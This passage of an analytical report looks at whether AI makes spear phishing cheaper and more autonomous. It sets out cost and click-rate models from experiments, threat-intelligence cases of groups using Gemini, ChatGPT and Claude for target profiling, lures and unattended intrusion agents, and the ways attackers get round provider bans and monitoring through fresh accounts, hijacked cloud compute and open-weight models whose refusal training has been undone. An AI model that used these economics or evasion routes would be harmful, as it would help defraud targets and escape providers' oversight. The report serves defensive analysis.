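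Even if an expert spends 30 minutes on each email, AI's advantage in the model is smaller than the researchers suggest. They conclude that AI becomes more profitable than human experts at around 5,000 targets, assuming the lower wage. But with their published inputs, automation saves a little over $1 per target at that wage, so recovering the cost of the tool takes about 15,600 targets. An expert would need 7,800 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work, to write to that many people, so an attacker in a hurry might still prefer the tool.

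The paper's headline claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable is also easy to misread. At the lower wage and middle conversion rate, the AI's profit per message is only about 2.7 times the expert's. The gap in profit per hour is much larger because the calculation assumes 60 AI messages an hour but only two written by hand. It also leaves out the development cost. The published hourly profits for the lower wage imply increases of 36-fold at the high conversion rate and 82-fold at the middle one, so it is unclear where the 50 comes from.

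The model may also understate AI's profitability because it assumes a US engineer's wage for building the tool but only $2.25 an hour for the attacker. If a programmer built the tool for $10 an hour, it would cost $2,600 and break even at about 1,600 targets.

The most important omission is the work after the click. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that leaving it out probably makes phishing look too profitable. In the middle case, the profit would disappear if each click took 81 minutes of work at $2.25 an hour, or three and a half minutes at the average US wage of $34.55. But an attacker can ignore most clicks. If only the 2.35% that succeed required work, the attacker could spend about 57 hours on each theft at the lower wage, or two and a half hours at the higher one, before losing the profit. That may be enough time to misuse a stolen password, but at US wages it would be too little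 for weeks of conversation.

### What a message costs by hand and by machine

The evidence that AI makes the messages themselves cheaper is much stronger. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes to research a person and write the email by hand. That time would cost $1.26 at the lower wage and $19.36 at the US wage. Their tool did the same work for about four cents, making it about 30 to 480 times cheaper. When people could correct the AI's work, they spent an average of two minutes and 41 seconds per message, 92% less time than by hand.

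Czybik and colleagues found a smaller saving because their human writer worked faster. The writer took 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails, or seven minutes each. The models produced 4,010 emails in about 50 hours, or one every 45 seconds. The researchers put the cost at about $100 for computing and $20 for web searches, which is less than three cents per email. Seven minutes of human work would cost $0.26 at the lower wage and $4.03 at the US wage.

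The 34 minutes are probably more than a person needs. The researchers who took that long were trying to collect as much information as their tool did. The author in Braunschweig stopped after seven minutes, and 24.2% of recipients still clicked.

Clicks are a fairer basis for comparison than emails, because the human-written emails in Braunschweig worked better. The AI emails drew 330 clicks. At the human click rate, a person would have to write to about 1,364 people to get as many:

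330 / 0.242 × 7 minutes ≈ 159 hours.

That is about four weeks of full-time work. The AI needed 3,310 emails, which cost about $100 and took about 42 hours of computing. Each click cost about $0.30 with AI. A person would have spent 29 minutes per click, which would cost $1.08 at the lower wage and nearly $17 at the US wage.

The person would also have contacted fewer than half as many people, so there would have been fewer chances for someone to report the campaign. An attacker limited to one organisation may care more about this than about the cost, because there are only so many employees to target. If the same click rates applied to 4,000 employees, human-written emails would get nearly 970 clicks and AI emails about 400.

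### When each method pays

Generic phishing needs neither a profile nor a special tool, so personalisation is worthwhile only if the extra clicks cover its added cost. In Braunschweig, it raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4% among people with public information. If 2.35% of clicks lead to a payoff of $136, a click is worth about $3.20. The extra clicks are worth about $0.14 per message, or $0.11 after subtracting $0.03 for the AI. An attacker who had to spend $16,120 on the tool would need about 140,000 targets to do better than with generic phishing. An attacker who already has the tool, or can share its cost, benefits from the first message.

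Whether to have a person write the emails depends on the value of a click. Let *v* be that value, *p*ₕ and *p*ₐ the click rates of human and AI emails, and *c* the cost of an AI email. Writing by hand pays if

*v* × (*p*ₕ − *p*ₐ) > *wt* − *c*.

In Braunschweig, the click rate for human-written emails was about 14 percentage points higher than for the model's, and each email took seven minutes to write. Writing by hand therefore pays when a click is worth more than about $1.70 at the lower wage, or about $29 at the US wage. At $3.20 a click, it pays only at the lower wage. This fits what the insiders said about coerced labour, although they were talking about conversations, not emails. If a stronger model matches the human click rate, writing by hand gains no extra clicks and no longer pays.

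In the middle case of Heiding and colleagues' model, having people check the AI-written emails cuts hourly profit from $98 to about $40 at the lower wage, because the checks take time and hardly raise the click rate.

A single target can be valuable enough to justify high preparation costs. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) makes this exception to its rule that attacks with such costs have to reach many people.

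Calder could be such a target. If she can approve a $50,000 payment and the conversion rate is still 2.35%, a click from her is worth $1,175. A click rate 14 percentage points higher would be worth about $165 for seven minutes of work. Nobody would build a $16,120 tool to write to her alone, but an attacker with access to an agent could have it draft the email for a few cents and then check the profile by hand.

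Heiding and colleagues make an exception to their model for attacks that aim at disruption rather than money, such as the 2016 spear-phishing attack on John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. The model assigns no monetary value to disruption, but an attacker who wants one particular person's emails gains little by saving half an hour of work.

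## What attackers have been seen to automate

Experiments and cost estimates suggest what criminals could automate, but evidence of what they have automated comes mostly from companies that sell AI models, email services or security software, each of which sees only part of an operation.

The company that runs a model sees what an attacker typed and what the model answered. If somebody asks a chatbot who approves payments at Ruth Calder's orchestra, and then asks for a polite email to her, the company can connect the two requests. It usually can't see whether the attacker sent the email or what Calder did with it. The orchestra has the email, the sign-in records and perhaps a missing payment, but it can't prove from a fluent email that a model wrote it or that nobody checked it before it was sent.

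Investigators occasionally find an attacker's server open to the internet, with target lists, instructions and logs. These servers are the best evidence of who did what, but they cover only attackers careless enough to leave them exposed. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and many sell protection against the threats they describe.

### Target research and lures

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for February 2026, which covers the last quarter of 2025, describes several government-backed groups that used Gemini, Google's AI model, to prepare phishing attacks. APT42, an Iranian group, used it to search for official email addresses and research potential business partners to find a credible reason for writing. The group also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get a response. UNC2970, a North Korean group that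 poses as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to profile valuable targets and collect job roles and salaries at security and defence companies.

In these cases, AI helped with profiling and writing. People chose the targets and asked the questions, and nothing suggests that a model sent the messages. Google also says attackers use models for "rapport-building phishing", in which the attacker keeps up a believable conversation before sending anything malicious. But its examples show people using Gemini for personas and translation, not a model corresponding with a target by itself.

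Google linked research by UNC6418, a group it has not attributed to any country, to a later attack. The group used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards Google saw it target all of these accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The link was weaker for Temp.HEX, a Chinese group that compiled information on people in Pakistan. Google did not see it attack those people, but the group later included similar targets in Pakistan in a campaign.

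In the February report, Google Threat Intelligence Group also said that criminals, state hackers and activists were increasingly interested in agents, including for automating spear phishing. It had found a tool advertised as having autonomous agents, but no evidence that anyone was using such abilities in real attacks.

OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a group of accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for the conversation step. The scammers mostly had it translate chats between Chinese and Japanese or English, and sometimes asked it for a reply in the voice of an invented young woman. As in the scam compounds, people did the work with the model's help. They typically approached men who appeared to be over 40, often in medical professions, and frequently commented on posts about golf.

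OpenAI could see that some of the scams failed, because the scammers had the model translate messages in which targets called them out or told them to go away. Other conversations mentioned transactions of thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not see whether anyone had paid, though it thinks the scammers succeeded in at least some cases.

### From answering questions to acting

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for May 2026 reports that attackers asked models for organisation charts of large companies, especially of their finance, internal security and human resources departments. Such a chart could help an attacker identify who can approve payments, a task the agents in the profiling experiments never had to do. The attackers still asked the questions themselves, so AI only assisted with choosing targets. Another attacker tried to learn the exact make and model of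 one person's computer and asked for photos of the person using it.

The same report describes agents that acted on their own findings. A group with suspected links to China used them against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One system recorded what it learned about the target and used that record to switch between scanning tools, while another looked for security flaws and checked them. After people chose the targets and installed the tools, this technical reconnaissance ran largely unattended. The agents were examining computers, so they did not have to work out which of two people with the same name was the finance manager.

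PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones, is closer to the last step of a phishing campaign. Once installed, it sends a description of the screen to a Gemini model, which returns the next action for the software to perform, such as tapping a button. It can also record and reuse the victim's PIN or unlock pattern. The operator supplies the goal, and the software can work toward it unattended. A system like this could conceivably operate a victim's banking app. However, Google describes the software's capabilities and does not report that anyone lost money to it. Google also found no app containing PROMPTSPY in the Google Play store.

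### Thousands of credentials in six hours

Google Threat Intelligence Group's next report was *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* (September 2026). In its most widely reported case, an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then assembled a group of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the agents scanned for weaknesses and collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. They fixed errors and changed internet addresses without a human operator.

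CyberInsider also reports that the break-in happened before the agents were deployed. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* opens by saying the agents carried out the break-in too, but later says the attacker compromised the cloud first in order to deploy them. The agents therefore did the scanning and collecting unattended, and their ability to fix errors is one element of self-directed work. The attacker supplied the instructions and the stolen infrastructure.

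The agents got the credentials by finding weaknesses in computer systems, so they didn't have to fool anyone with a message. The case is good evidence that criminals are willing to let agents run unsupervised for hours, but no evidence that an agent can persuade someone like Calder. Stolen credentials can give a phishing campaign real accounts to write from, but none of these articles reports that the attacker used them this way.

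*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes another case from the September report, in which a group linked to China was experimenting with an automated pipeline for breaking into systems and exploiting the access. The group used several models to write attack code, create spear-phishing lures and fix errors for the pipeline. This case comes closest of those here to making lures part of an automated attack. But the group was still building the pipeline, and Mitchell mentions no email that reached a target, so it is safest to count the writing as assisted rather than automated.

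Mitchell also reports that Google had not seen anyone successfully deploy interactive AI bots in live political influence campaigns. Such a bot would have to convince strangers over several messages, as would a phishing agent that answers replies.

Press accounts differ on how much Google ruled out in September. SiliconANGLE reported that Google ruled out all fully autonomous attacks on real targets. CyberInsider and Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, reported that Google meant only pipelines that find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker). The narrower version is more plausible because the six-hour campaign had already run unattended against real targets.

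### The intrusions of autumn 2026

In penetration testing, companies pay someone to attack them and report the weaknesses. By October, attackers were using so many agents designed for this work that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised defenders on this kind of intrusion. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for November 2026 reported what Google considers the first fully automated intrusion.

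The system behind the attack, exploit_agent, compares versions of widely used software from before and after an update to work out which flaw the update fixed. It then writes an attack and uses it on computers that don't have the update. The software makers already knew about these flaws, so even this system was not the zero-day pipeline that Google had ruled out in September. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) adds that the server held data stolen from victims, but that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Such tools often leave recognisable traces, and some of the attacks they write don't work.

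*Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* (Mancini, 2026) reports that Google placed the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. The operator's involvement seems to contradict the claim of full automation, unless the operator only set up and started the system.

Other investigators found human operators too. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) examines more than 20 exposed control panels for Cairn, a system of hacking agents. The panels were probably in malicious use, and they showed how attackers selected targets and directed the agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers three attacks that the security company TrendAI reconstructed from exposed servers.

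In an earlier case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a Chinese-backed group used the company's model Claude to try to break into about 30 companies. MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026* reports that a few of the attempts succeeded. The table compares all six cases.

| Case | What AI did | What people did | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | 80–90% of the work | Decided at four to six critical points in each attempt | Supervised |
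| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Identified fixed flaws, wrote attacks and ran them | Set up the system and its access to models | Unattended |
| Cairn, reported October 2026 | Investigated targets and tried to break in | Chose targets and directed the agents | Supervised or unattended |
| CyberStrikeAI in Japan, October 2026 | Most steps from reconnaissance to data theft and reports | Set up the platform, and perhaps more | Probably unattended |
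| Second attack in Japan, August–September 2026 | Helped with planning and tools | Led the attack | Assisted |
| Third attack in Japan, January–October 2026 | Helped build tools and scripts | Ran at least six campaigns | Assisted, in set-up only |

Of these six cases, only CyberStrikeAI clearly included a typical phishing component. The platform could generate forms and fake login pages in Japanese, which would automate making the page a phishing link opens. The Hacker News does not say whether any victim visited such a page. The agents tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and produced a report on each. TrendAI attributed the reports to the platform rather than to a person taking notes because they all had the same format.

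Some attackers also have little reason to remove people, because they have few decisions to make. If the group in Anthropic's case made one attempt per company, four to six decisions per attempt would total 120 to 180. At an assumed ten minutes per decision, that is 20 to 30 hours of work. At the same rate, a phishing campaign against 10,000 people with five decisions each would need more than 8,000 hours. A spy with few targets can therefore supervise an agent closely, but a fraudster who wants to tailor messages to thousands of people has to let it run unattended.

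### Whether unattended spear phishing is already in use

None of these cases documents a spear-phishing campaign that ran unattended from choosing a target to receiving the money, though how much that absence means is less clear.

The best reason to think fully automated spear phishing campaigns already exist is that they would be cheap and hard to recognise. In experiments, software has profiled people, then written and sent them emails without human help, for a few cents each. Criminals have the motive, and rented phishing services already combine AI-written text with sending tools. The attacks of autumn 2026 show that criminals trust agents to run alone. Google reported in November 2025 that the underground market for AI tools was maturing, with several products designed to support phishing.

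Investigators could easily miss such a campaign. Suppose each one has a chance *d* that somebody recognises it as unattended and publishes the evidence. If *n* campaigns have taken place and their chances of exposure are independent, the probability that nobody has reported any of them is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If each campaign run without human approval has a 10% chance (*d*) of being publicly identified as such, the probability of there being no published case stays above 5% for up to 28 campaigns. If *d* is 1%, it stays above 5% for up to 298. A low *d* is realistic because recipients see only the email and can't tell whether anyone approved it. The lack of a published case is therefore weak evidence against a few dozen such campaigns, but better evidence against thousands.

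The best argument that AI still mostly assists people with spear phishing is that people were involved wherever investigators could see how attackers persuaded their targets. APT42 asked for personas, and the scammers in Cambodia translated one message at a time. Limited visibility doesn't fully explain this pattern, because investigators have looked inside exposed servers and found agents running by themselves. Those agents were breaking into computers, not persuading people. Otto writes that, before the November report, Google had mostly seen attackers use AI to speed up work that people still directed, including writing lures.

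Attackers also have reasons to automate intrusion first. Tools such as Cairn and CyberStrikeAI already exist, and attackers can quickly tell whether a scan has worked. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro that all threat actors can be assumed to use AI "in some capacity". That would be true even if nearly all of them used it as an assistant.

The two arguments conflict less when each step is considered separately. Some criminals are probably already sending AI-personalised emails that nobody reads first, because the technology is cheap and mistakes do them little harm. Agents are much less likely to be routinely answering replies from suspicious recipients and obtaining payments by themselves, since experiments have not shown this for spear phishing and no case here documents it. Logs from an attacker's server could settle the question if they showed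 individual emails going out and the agent answering replies, with no commands from an operator in between.

### What bans and monitoring achieve

A company that runs a model can refuse a request, close the account and use what it learned to recognise similar requests. In its February report, Google says it disabled the accounts and other resources of the groups it described. Gemini did not comply when the Chinese group UNC795 asked it for forbidden hacking tools. Much of the evidence above also comes from monitoring, since Google and OpenAI could describe these groups only because the groups used their services.

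Requests that help with phishing are harder to recognise than requests for attack code, because asking who works in an orchestra's finance department or for a courteous email about building repairs is harmless in most conversations. Google says that UNC2970's profiling blurred the line between ordinary professional research and reconnaissance. A ban can also come too late, as UNC6418 had already used the addresses it had looked for by the time Google saw its phishing campaign.

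Attackers can replace banned accounts, too. Google Threat Intelligence Group found in May that some had automated the registration of new accounts and were exploiting free trials. This limits what bans can do to the economics of phishing. If a replacement account costs *a* and the attacker gets *k* emails out of it before the next ban, bans add

*a* / *k*

to the cost of each email. At an assumed $20 per account and 1,000 emails, that is two cents. In the middle case of Heiding and colleagues' cost model, an email earns a profit of about $1.63, so the company would have to close each account within about 12 emails to make the campaign unprofitable. At the 10% click rate from Braunschweig, the limit would be about 87 emails.

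Bans may still raise that price. Mitchell reports that the average underground price of accounts for Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools more than doubled in 2026. Bans may have made accounts scarcer, but demand may also have grown. Some attackers use other people's accounts instead. Matthews reports that victims faced charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total, after attackers used their cloud accounts to run AI. The company running the model sees a legitimate customer's account, but a bill that large will probably alert the customer.

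Xanthorox, a criminal toolkit, was advertised as a private, self-hosted AI that could write malware and phishing messages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini. The providers of those products could therefore still monitor its requests and cut off its access.

Open-weight models remove that control. Their developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download and run the model on their own computer. No outside company sees the prompts, and there is no account to close. If the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, the attacker can try to undo that training in private. Taking the model off the internet would not affect copies already downloaded.

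Running a capable model requires suitable hardware, which some attackers steal. According to SiliconANGLE, Google suspects the Chinese-linked group UNC6508 of running open-weight models inside cloud accounts it had broken into, which would have kept commercial AI services from monitoring its prompts. The cloud company and its customer may still notice the unexplained computing, and CyberInsider recommends watching for it. An attacker who owns a suitable graphics card avoids that risk too, and a single card was enough to run the models in the Braunschweig experiment.

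exploit_agent combined locally hosted models with leading commercial ones, so commercial models evidently still offer attackers something. But as open-weight models improve, fewer attackers will need an account that a provider can close, and provider reports will cover a smaller share of what criminals do. Mail filters, employees who report suspicious emails and banks that check payments will then matter more, because they can work regardless of which model wrote the email.
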